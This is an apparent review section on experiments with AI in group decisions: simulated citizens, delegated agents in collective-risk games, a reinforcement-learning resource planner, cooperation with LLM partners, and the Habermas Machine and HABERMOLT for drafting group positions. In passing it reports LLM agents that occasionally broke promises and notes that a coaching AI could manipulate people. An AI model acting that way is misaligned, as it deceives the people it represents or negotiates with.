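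In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 640 Korean personas and asked them about environmental and family policy. The answers differed from those in national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. With one model, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers about 46 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for real people.

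The personas then debated in groups of six, and between 35 and 50 percent changed sides. But the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each persona saw only its own earlier statements. A transcript that reads like persuasion is therefore poor evidence that the participants influenced one another.

The most direct test used a real public deliberation from 2017 about whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from survey records and put them through a shorter version of the process. By the end of the real deliberation, 59.2 percent of the panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction. But with all six models, a majority of the simulated citizens wanted to stop.

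The simulation used only five facts about each person and left out the expert sessions of the real event, so richer simulations might do better. For now, simulated citizens cannot substitute for the public. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues likewise say that KITA AI's results are not a consultation with the population. A ministry could still use such a system to collect possible objections before it meets the people affected, since the Korean personas produced varied arguments on both sides. But the surveys recorded opinions, not reasons, so Jang and colleagues could not check whether real citizens would have made the same arguments.

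## Experiments on shared resources and collective risk

To find out how real people behave in these games, researchers pay volunteers according to how they play, so that generosity costs them money.

### Sending a program to play

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups avoid a shared loss more often when programs play for them. The experiment used the six-player game with its original 90 percent risk. In one version, each player chose one of five programs. Three contributed a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. A "reciprocal" program contributed only if the others had put in enough in the previous round, and a "compensator" only if they had put in 10 units or less. The screen labeled the programs with letters, so their names didn't suggest which were generous.

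In a second version, players customised an agent by setting its first payment, a threshold, and what it should pay when the others' total in the previous round was above, at or below that threshold. In a third version, three people played alongside three agents copied from groups that had succeeded in the second.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 | 66.7% |
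| Six agents chosen from the list | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| Six customised agents | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 | 68.8% |

Groups of delegates can evidently solve the dilemma, but these counts are too small to establish that they do so more often than people. If delegation made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 would occur by chance about 36 percent of the time. Pooling all the groups that delegated (20 successes in 23) lowers that figure only to about 20 percent. The people-only groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not assign players at random to play or to delegate. In Milinski's original study, only 5 of 10 groups of people succeeded at the same risk. Most players were students, and Domingos and colleagues reported in the 2021 version of the paper that the pandemic prevented further sessions with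 customised agents and mixed groups.

The players' choices of program are more informative, because 90 players made them. Fewer players chose the program that never pays than the researchers' model, based on how people play for themselves, had predicted, and more chose the reciprocal program or the one that always pays 4. Of the 48 customised agents, about 31 percent always paid 2, 41 percent made up for low payments by others, and only 8 percent never paid. By contrast, experiments have often found that people who delegate to other people choose selfish representatives and let them take the blame.

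Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the result to commitment. People who decide round by round may see others hold back, feel betrayed and stop paying. In the groups of people that failed, payments of zero became more common between the fourth and sixth rounds. People who must choose their whole strategy beforehand think about the target and cannot retaliate halfway through.

If this explanation is right, the program itself may matter little. In earlier experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues, people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines, and just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation. A binding written plan might therefore work as well as an agent. The agent's practical advantage would be that it can carry out a complicated plan without anyone having to enforce it.

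Most participants in both delegation versions said they would rather play for themselves next time, though those who had customised an agent were more willing to delegate again. Fernández Domingos and colleagues see this as reluctance to give up control. Boredom may also have contributed, since participants had nothing to do but watch.

The mixed groups did no better than people alone. In the successful mixed groups, people more often paid 4 units than in people-only groups, but they also more often paid nothing. Some of them may have been relying on the agents, as simulated people learned to do in Terrucha and colleagues' study. Of the 15 people in failed mixed groups, 12 believed the humans had paid more than the agents, although the agents had paid very slightly more. In successful mixed groups, where the agents had paid about 8 percent more, 16 of 33 people believed this.

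The researchers conclude that people blame the agents for failure, which goes somewhat beyond the data, because the question was who had paid more and only five groups failed. Still, the pattern is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine. Members of a failed agreement could blame the software and never examine their own payments, which would widen the accountability gap.

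### A larger experiment with a different result

In a later, larger experiment, much the same team (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*) recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk. In 71 groups the members programmed agents, and in 44 they played for themselves. In some groups each player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and in others any whole number from 0 to 4. Each agent's program had an opening payment, a table of responses to the others' average payment, and a second table that replaced the first once the common account reached a level the agent's owner had chosen.

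This time, groups that delegated succeeded less often. In the first game, 59 percent of them reached the target, compared with 84 percent of the groups that played for themselves. With five payment levels, the difference was statistically significant: 91 percent of the groups that played for themselves succeeded (20 of 22), compared with about half of the 44 groups that delegated. With three levels, the success rates did not differ significantly.

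The people who delegated were not selfish, as their agents contributed something in more rounds than people did when playing in person. But the agents lacked precision. A person who sees 76 units in the account before the last round can add the missing 4, while the agents followed tables that did not account for the shortfall. Their groups' totals varied widely, and when totals are spread evenly around a target, half of them fall short.

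A group that fails also loses the most when it just misses the target. At a 50 percent risk, a player in a group that pays nothing can expect to keep 20 units, the same as a player who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds. If the group stops at 76 units, each member has paid 19 on average and can expect to keep only 10.5.

After the first game, the groups learned that they would play again, and the delegators could revise their programs. In the version with three payment levels, delegating groups overshot in the first game, paying an average of 92 units, and paid an average of 80 in the second. Delegators whose group had failed raised their payments. Groups whose members had played for themselves and failed tended to pay less the second time, though there were only seven such groups. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators treat a shortfall as an error to correct, whereas people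 who watched each other hold back treat it as a betrayal.

They attribute the difference from the earlier experiment to smaller groups, a lower risk and more payment levels. The payment levels cannot fully explain it, because delegation did not raise the success rate even with the original three levels. The other changes coincided with a move from the laboratory to the internet and a new way of programming the agents, so nobody can yet tell which one mattered. The clearest lesson for designing an AI delegate is that it should be able to notice and fill a gap near the deadline. A language model can calculate the gap but may still not fill it, as Huynh and colleagues found when Qwen3 failed in the last round.

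### A planner for a common pool

With delegates, each player's money stays under separate control, whereas a social planner divides a shared pool. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) built a social planner at Google DeepMind and tested it in a game about a field of flowers, as reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*.

The field starts with 200 flowers. In each round a manager hands out flowers to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, but the field never holds more than 200 and cannot recover from zero. If the manager hands out 50 each and everyone returns 36, the field refills and each player can keep 14 in every round. If everyone returns half, the field shrinks by 30 percent a round, and after ten rounds fewer than six flowers remain. Each player does best in the short run by returning nothing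 while the others restore the field.

The researchers compared the planner with simple rules of the form

*e* = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*,

where *e* is what a player receives, *R* is the number of flowers in the field, *c* is what that player returned in the last round, and *C* is what all four returned. When *w* is 1, everyone gets an equal share, so free-riders lose nothing. When *w* is 0, shares are proportional to returns. A player who returns nothing then receives nothing, has nothing to return in the next round either, and is out for good.

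To train the planner, Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games that people played under different values of *w*, then trained neural networks to imitate the players. The planner practised on these imitations by trial and error. Its reward was the total number of flowers that the players kept, with no term for equality.

The first test with new human players involved 640 people in 160 groups, 40 under each rule. Each game had a limit of 40 rounds, which the players did not know. Inequality in the table is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone ends with the same amount and rises as the shares become more unequal.

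| Rule | Games that lasted with at least one player | Games that lasted with all four | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150 percent more in total under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best of the three alternatives, and the total was split more evenly. Inequality was low under the other two rules because everyone ended up poor in most of those games.

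On sustainability alone, the planner's lead is smaller than the totals suggest. A third of its games still collapsed. It did not keep the field going significantly longer than the proportional rule, or keep significantly more people in the game than the half-and-half rule. But it usually kept the field going and often kept the group together, a combination that none of the simple rules achieved.

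The simulated players predicted these results closely, unlike the simulated Korean citizens, who got the outcome of a real deliberation wrong. The simulated players had learned from hundreds of runs of the same game, but no government has that many examples of the same treaty to learn from.

### The rule people could read off it

The planner had learned to be stricter when flowers were scarce. It gave the most to players who returned the most, and it usually excluded a free-rider for one to five rounds before making a fairly large offer, which gave that player something to return. As the field filled, it moved towards equal shares.

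A neural network is hard to explain to the people it governs, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that behaves in a similar way. It keeps the formula above but lets *w* depend on the field:

*w* = (*R*/200)²².

The high exponent keeps shares almost proportional until the field is nearly full. Someone who returned nothing in the last round receives 50 flowers from a full field, about 15 when it holds 190, 4 when it holds 180, and practically none when it holds 150. The researchers should wait this long before sharing equally because, in simulations, players who came back while the field was low received portions too small for them to take a real part.

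In a second experiment, players kept about as much in total under the readable rule as under the planner, and shared it more equally. The researchers then retrained the planner on the new games and ran a third experiment with 80 groups per system. The retrained planner produced a higher total, but again with more inequality. Players still preferred the readable rule, judging it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and more of them wanted to play under it again.

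Players may have preferred the readable rule itself, the explanation that came with it, or both, because the instructions differed. Players under the readable rule were told how the manager would respond to the state of the field, while those under the neural network were told only that it was designed to make everyone as much money as possible. A test that described the network's behaviour equally well would help separate the two causes.

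A fourth experiment tested whether the planner worked only on beginners. Eighty groups played three games in a row, under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. The total rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule.

None of these players chose the rule they played under, so the experiments tested a planner rather than human-AI coupling. But people can read the rule, which makes coupling possible. A fishing cooperative could see that with an exponent of 22 the rule tolerates free-riders only when stocks are nearly full, vote for a lower exponent, and know roughly what it would give up. Koster and colleagues suggest that machine learning should inform policymakers in this way rather than replace them.

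The experiments also compared the planner only with three fixed formulas, which it beat. Nobody has shown that it would do better than the strongest alternative, letting people talk and organise themselves. Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage a shared resource by organising themselves, and in laboratory games people cooperate more when they can talk, exclude free-riders or sign contracts, but players in the flower game could do none of these.

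### Telling people that a partner is an AI

Coordination aids also depend on whether people will keep a bargain with a machine. Researchers call the tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people the "machine penalty". The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding that varies with the partner's behaviour and the social setting. Earlier experiments, including those in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found less cooperation when people knew they faced an algorithm. Newer experiments show that cooperation depends heavily on the design.

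Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people at two British universities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another. Without any chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. One conversation before the first round raised this to 84 percent, and talking before every round raised it to 85 percent. People who talked before every round with another human cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who talked with the AI, although that difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

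So conversation seems able to remove the penalty, at least when the AI is trustworthy. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos did not test human pairs without chat, so their experiment cannot show whether the penalty exists when players can't talk. Chats could also last up to 120 seconds with the AI, but only 40 with a human partner.

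People most often played tit for tat with a human partner, copying the partner's last move, but cooperated with the AI whatever it did. They almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. This matters for inspection schemes, because even a monitor that catches every violation deters less cheating if the other side often doesn't punish it.

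Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 participants play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner they would not meet again. Partners exchanged messages before every choice. The AI agents had one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued their own payoff, cooperative agents tried to help the human, and fair agents balanced the two with a slight preference for themselves. When participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and also less with cooperative agents, which always cooperated.

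People often agreed to cooperate with the helpful agents and then cheated them. In the game Anwar and Georgalos used, anyone who cheated faced the same AI in the next round, and GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did. An agent that meets someone only once cannot punish them this way. A delegate that always concedes could therefore encourage the cheating that an agreement is supposed to prevent.

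Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. The personas differed in many other ways, including how they argued, so this result doesn't show that breaking promises earns trust. Even occasional breaches would be hard to defend in an agent that represents a government.

In larger groups, it may matter less whether people think a player is an AI or a human. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people in groups of three humans and one simple program. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. Each round, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a common account. The researchers multiplied the account by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 to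 its giver. Average contributions under the two labels differed by less than half a token, and the data rule out an effect of more than 5 tokens.

This result may apply only when individual payments are hidden. Players saw only the group's total, and they did not react detectably to whether the program paid everything, matched the others or paid nothing. If people cannot tell that one member gives nothing, they have little reason to care whether that member is a human or an AI. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the effect of the label might return if players could see individual payments, as parties to a treaty usually can. Most of their participants also said they would not blame the AI for a failure, which fits poorly with the earlier finding from mixed groups.

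Unlike all these partners, a delegate acts on someone's behalf. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,198 people showed more concern for a machine's payoff, and returned its favours more, when they knew a human would receive the money. People may therefore treat an AI that openly bargains for a fishing village better than one with no visible owner. By the same reasoning, they might transfer their hostility towards a rival to the rival's delegate, though the experiment did not test this.

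People and AI agents may also respond differently to the same advice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Part of the study placed 240 people and 240 AI-controlled players in 24 rooms of 20 drivers, with 5, 10 or 15 agents in each room. A traffic service that expected both to react alike would misjudge where congestion would occur, so coordination could fail even if nobody were selfish.

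### From the laboratory to states and AI companies

Once play began, no owner could change or recall an agent, a level of commitment that no treaty can enforce. If any benefit of delegation came from this commitment, much of that benefit could disappear when a government can replace its delegate after an election, or a company after a bad quarter. Governments would need a way to hold their delegates to the agreement, such as money deposited in advance, and they would have to negotiate that themselves.

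The planner had an even greater advantage because it controlled the shared resource, so it could cut a free-rider's share immediately and restore it a few rounds later. A fisheries authority or an irrigation board can do something similar, but nobody can withhold the atmosphere from a country that pollutes it. AI companies mostly control their own computing power, so a planner could restrain them only if they drew it from a common supply.

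Real parties also start out unequal, whereas all members of a group in the delegation and planner games began in the same position. Huynh and colleagues note that inequality changes how often human groups reach a collective-risk target. The readable rule would need changes to suit unequal parties, because its proportional part rewards the absolute amount a player returns. If a poor member returned all 10 of their flowers and the only other contributor returned 60 out of 80, the poor member would get a seventh of that part and the rich member would get six times as much.

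Laboratory stakes are also small. Participants in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos earned £14.89 on average, including a show-up fee. Larger sums might make people more careful or more tempted to cheat, and no laboratory can offer stakes like the loss of a fishery or a permanent military advantage. The most hopeful result in the larger delegation experiment was that people corrected their agents after a failure, but groups facing an irreversible loss would have no chance to do so.

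In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, both partners saw every move immediately and without error. A rival can't observe a secret training run this way, so a friendly conversation between two delegates would be weaker evidence of what their owners were doing. Each volunteer also answered only to themselves, whereas a diplomat answers to ministries, voters and allies, and a chief executive answers to investors. An agent that serves a government or company may first have to settle a dispute inside it.

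The findings apply more readily to small commons with reliable meters. Fernández Domingos and colleagues give the example of an apartment building whose tenants share solar panels and a battery, and whose AI agents decide how much power each household draws. The tenants have similar stakes and can talk to one another, the meter records each household's use, and running short of stored power for an evening does no lasting harm. A trial there could compare the readable rule, a tenants' meeting, and the two combined, which the flower game did not do.

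## Experiments on AI systems that draft a group's common position

Tenants who share a battery may also disagree about whether to use it to cut their bills or keep it full in case of a blackout. A rule for dividing the electricity cannot settle this, because the tenants first need to agree on a goal. The best-tested AI mediator for such disagreements is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate.

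### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system mostly on groups of five. Members worked alone at their screens without speaking to one another. They spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion with reasons, in about 65 words on average.
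2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as ballots, counts them by a rule called the Schulze method, and keeps the winner.
5. The members see several statements that won such simulated elections and rank them. A second Schulze count, this time of real votes, picks one.
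6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
8. The members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The members make the final choice, but they see only a few of the drafts. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), each of four simulated elections had 16 candidate drafts, and the members ranked only the four winners. The software had therefore discarded 60 of the 64 drafts before anyone read them.

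### What the 2024 study found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each winning statement, but they were not professionals and could not revise their drafts after criticism. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, though members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

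Critiques improved the statements, with between 64 and 68 percent of final choices favouring the revised version. People might prefer a later draft simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers asked 245 others to write critiques and then compare two kinds of new draft, one from a system given the critiques and one from a system that was not. Participants ranked the drafts written with the critiques higher.

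Opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of main experiments, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

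Agreement stayed the same when 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, without any group statement. However, an exploratory analysis found convergence similar to that seen with AI statements when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, draft a shared text. The study did not test the most obvious alternative, letting the members talk to one another.

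To see whether the statements neglected minorities, the researchers used software to place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group's statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques.

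A minority could gain influence over the text and still lose supporters, because members' own views tended to move toward the majority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, though they could have missed a small effect. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses, and the machine did not check facts.

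The system used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, that Google DeepMind had trained further on participants' ratings and rankings. It did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions. When the researchers removed parts one at a time, they found that the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The rule for counting the votes is therefore important, because choosing the right draft mattered more than writing well.

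### How a majority can get everything

The Schulze method compares every pair of options, and an option that beats each of the others wins. If there is a cycle, like the one among the three fishing plans, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect the options.

Suppose five tenants are considering three statements about their battery:

- A: use all of it to cut bills
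- B: keep half of it in reserve
- C: keep it full for blackouts

Three of five tenants rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank them in the reverse order. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks A, even though two tenants rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because a language model often writes several versions of the same idea. If people voted only for their first choice, two versions of a popular statement could split its supporters and let a less popular statement win. The method avoids this when the versions are interchangeable to every voter.

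Chooi and colleagues object that the method lets a slight majority override everyone else. They accept that minorities influenced the statements in the 2024 study, but point out that this was an average across groups. The two tenants who want backup power gain nothing from the influence minorities had in other groups.

### A veto that grows with the size of the minority

Chooi and colleagues propose a rule based on the "proportional veto core", which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Some members can together block a statement if there is a set of alternatives that all of them prefer to it, and

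share of all statements in that set > 1 − share of all members in the coalition.

The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. For the tenants, it works out as follows.

| Statement | Strongest objectors | Share of statements they all prefer | Share they need to exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two who want backup power | 67% | 60% | Out |
| B | The three who want lower bills | 33% | 40% | Stays |
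| C | The three who want lower bills | 67% | 40% | Out |

One way to find a group's common position is to give each option the same weight and let every voter reduce the weight of their least favourite remaining option at the same speed. In an example where tenants choose among options A, B and C, C is eliminated first because three tenants are reducing its weight. A is eliminated next, which leaves B.

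The rule protects minorities of every size. A coalition of 30 percent can block any statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70 percent of the list. The guarantee is weak when the list is short. In a group of five, a single member can block their last choice only if there are at least six statements. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups ranked four statements, so a lone dissenter could not have blocked any of them under this rule. Each simulated election had 16 statements, so a lone dissenter in a group of five could block their bottom three, but only if the model predicted their ranking correctly.

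The power to veto also depends on who writes the list. Suppose the system adds a near-copy of A, which uses the battery to cut bills every day except Christmas. The three tenants who want lower bills rank it just below A, and the other two rank it just above A. The three can now block B, because they prefer half the list to it and need only 40 percent. The other two can still block A but not the near-copy, which is the only statement left. The extra draft has changed the result from a compromise to almost exactly what the majority wanted. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, for example, picking voters at random and having a language model write a statement from each one's perspective.

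A language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so the researchers also devised a method that works from a sample. It repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favourite remaining statement, until one is left. The number of statements needed does not depend on the size of the population, but the mathematical guarantee requires a large sample. About 10,800 statements are needed to be 95 percent sure that no coalition could block the winner even by exceeding its required share by 10 percentage points. Nobody could read that many, so a model would have to predict the votes.

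Smaller samples worked well in simulations. The researchers had the language model GPT-5 mini play 100 voters with different backgrounds and write 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each voting rule picked a winner using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured how far the strongest coalition among all 100 voters exceeded the share it needed to block the winner. On abortion, this excess averaged 0.08 percentage points under the veto rule, 1.1 under the Schulze method and 8.7 when voters named only their first choice.

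The Schulze method did worse than the veto rule on every topic, but its average never exceeded about one point. The case for replacing it therefore depends less on its average than on groups like the five tenants, where it can fail badly. The differences could be larger in practice, because one small model played every voter and simulated people tend to agree more than real ones. The rules ranked in the same order on data about real people's preferences.

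The researchers also asked a language model to write the compromise. This worked fairly well for a mixed population but badly for a group of conservatives discussing abortion. When the model was given only the topic, its statements exceeded the limit by an average of 28 points, and even with descriptions of the 20 voters, they exceeded it by an average of 11. A position that a model generates as moderate can be far from moderate for the group it is meant to serve.

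### Participation, deliberation and equality

The American political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve three goals at once: including everyone, letting people think issues through, and giving each person an equal voice. A referendum includes everyone and counts each vote equally, but most voters do not deliberate together. An online forum can let everyone join and debate, but organised groups can dominate it. Fishkin's deliberative polls give a representative sample time, information and an equal chance to speak, but most citizens never take part. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether systems like the Habermas Machine could ease this trilemma.

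AI can help most by allowing more people to participate. A human mediator cannot combine a thousand written opinions, but the amount of text a language model can take in grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. However, the 2024 study tested groups of no more than five. In a large and varied group, a system that seeks the widest approval might produce statements too bland to be useful, and participants could not easily tell whether it had invented some of the opinions it was summarising.

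The paper suggests working in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten tables, and then combine the ten cluster statements. Residents could check the text at every stage. The method needs a safeguard for minorities, because majorities at each level can add up to much less than a majority overall. If a position needs only six people at a table, six tables in a cluster and six clusters to prevail, it could win with 216 supporters out of 1,000. Random seating makes such an extreme result very unlikely, but grouping residents by neighbourhood would make it more likely.

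Equal influence among participants depends on all three parts of the system. The writing model may leave out some people's views, the predicting model may wrongly predict how they would vote, and the counting rule may favour the majority. Language models can be less accurate about people who do not write in standard English, so those people could have less influence even if every ballot counts the same. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

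Before a group begins deliberating, an AI system could improve the discussion by answering questions of fact and helping people put their views into words. This would make up for the lack of expert witnesses in the 2024 study. But an AI that coaches people privately is also well placed to manipulate them.

The paper assumes that people report their views honestly. In the experiments, nothing important depended on the final statement, so participants had little reason to misstate their views. If the statement set a fishing quota, trawler companies might exaggerate their objections to get a revised draft that favored them. The paper leaves open how often this would happen and how to prevent it. More speculatively, it suggests that states, the users with the most practice at hiding what they want, could draft the text of international rules with an AI mediator and leave the highest-stakes details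 to ordinary diplomacy.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some philosophers object to the aim of the Habermas Machine. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the kind of agreement it produces and whose moral views it includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the objection as a conflict between optimising for consensus and preserving people's autonomy when they communicate with one another.

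Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, add that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. In their reading, he treats consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation, and does not think people should organise deliberation to produce it. Members of a group using the machine react to drafts instead of answering each other's arguments, and software calculates which draft they will find acceptable. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this "deliberation without citizens".

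The three tenants who want lower bills might accept B because another tenant explains that her medical equipment needs power, or because B is vaguely worded and they want to go home. They would give B the same approval rating in either case, but they would be likely to keep to the agreement when electricity prices rise only if they had accepted it for the first reason.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* makes the related complaint that the designers built the machine to move people towards agreement and then treated agreement as proof that it worked. This is partly unfair, because Google DeepMind trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, not to change their minds. But endorsement was both the training target and the main measure of success, and a high score does not show whether a compromise is good or empty.

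Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" need not mean consensus. A statement can report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may accept a result because the procedure was fair. They also stress that the machine's drafts are proposals, which people can criticise or reject. This answers the objection in principle, but training on approval ratings rewards a system for describing a disagreement only when members like to see it described. The 2024 study did not report how often the winning statements described disagreements.

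Zaghouani proposes software in which every draft would name the group's unresolved conflicts and include at least one criticism from a minority. The system would choose among drafts by a weighted score that rises with endorsement, coverage of the main views and attention to minorities, and falls when a draft leaves out important criticisms. It would also link each clause to the contributions behind it, and test the link by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would take effect until people ratified it.

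Nobody has yet tested whether this design leads to better discussions. The weights in the score are also political choices, since they determine how much approval a group should give up to keep a minority's point in the text. Zaghouani wants participants' representatives and facilitators to agree on limits for the weights in advance. That would leave the choice to people, but it would also give the group something new to argue about before it discussed the main question.

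### The charge of depoliticising conflict

Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue more broadly that politics depends on organised groups, such as parties, trade unions and social movements, which make conflicts public and give weaker people a way to press their case. A tool that collects opinions from separate individuals and returns an agreed text leaves these groups out. It may also treat conflicting interests as a misunderstanding. Cannery workers and trawler owners, for example, may understand each other perfectly and still want different quotas.

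The choice of questions can have the same effect. In the 2024 study, a language model suggested questions based on examples, and the researchers vetted them. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that a model trained on past data will find issues that have already divided people but miss arrangements that everyone takes for granted and someone ought to challenge. In a separate paper, *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández similarly concludes that the design narrows the realm of politics and gives people a secondary role.

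Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object that a few large companies control the leading AI systems and can use citizens' panels to improve their image. As evidence, they describe a 2023 European Union panel on virtual worlds that they observed. The organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles, and the panel's recommendations were friendly to business. But no AI mediator drafted those recommendations, so the case is better evidence about the influence of a panel's organisers than about software like the Habermas Machine.

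Some of the charge applies more to how people use the tool than to the tool itself. A fishing union and an association of trawler owners could each submit a position and criticise the drafts, and the union could still strike or walk out. Tessler and colleagues mention parties negotiating the wording of a law as a possible use. But nobody has tested the Habermas Machine on organised groups with opposing interests, and its success with strangers who had nothing at stake is weak evidence of how it would perform with such groups.

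The complaint about ownership is harder to answer with a better design. A public body could run an open model and publish its settings, but it would need the money and staff. Oleart and Palomo Hernández would rather spend the effort on strengthening unions, parties and public debate. Running such a model competes with that aim only if a government offers the software as a substitute for these, for example by running an online consultation and then declining to meet a union.

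### AI representatives that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still needs about an hour of each person's time for three questions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that avoids this time requirement by having an AI delegate deliberate for each user. At the time of writing, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and writes a memory, a plain-text record of the user's views that it uses in every deliberation. It checks the open deliberations at intervals the user has chosen and joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements, and may add one of its own. The Schulze method then selects the winning statement. Users can instead send an agent to a particular deliberation after it interviews them about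 that topic.

Deliberations have no fixed end. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking. Until the agents revise those rankings, the count includes preferences that neither a person nor an agent has expressed. Users can edit anything their agent has produced, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that an AI judge rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

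Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, because they could not directly measure whether the agents represented people faithfully. On their scale, 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had interviewed its user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that users ran on outside systems were just as similar as those from the platform's own agents.

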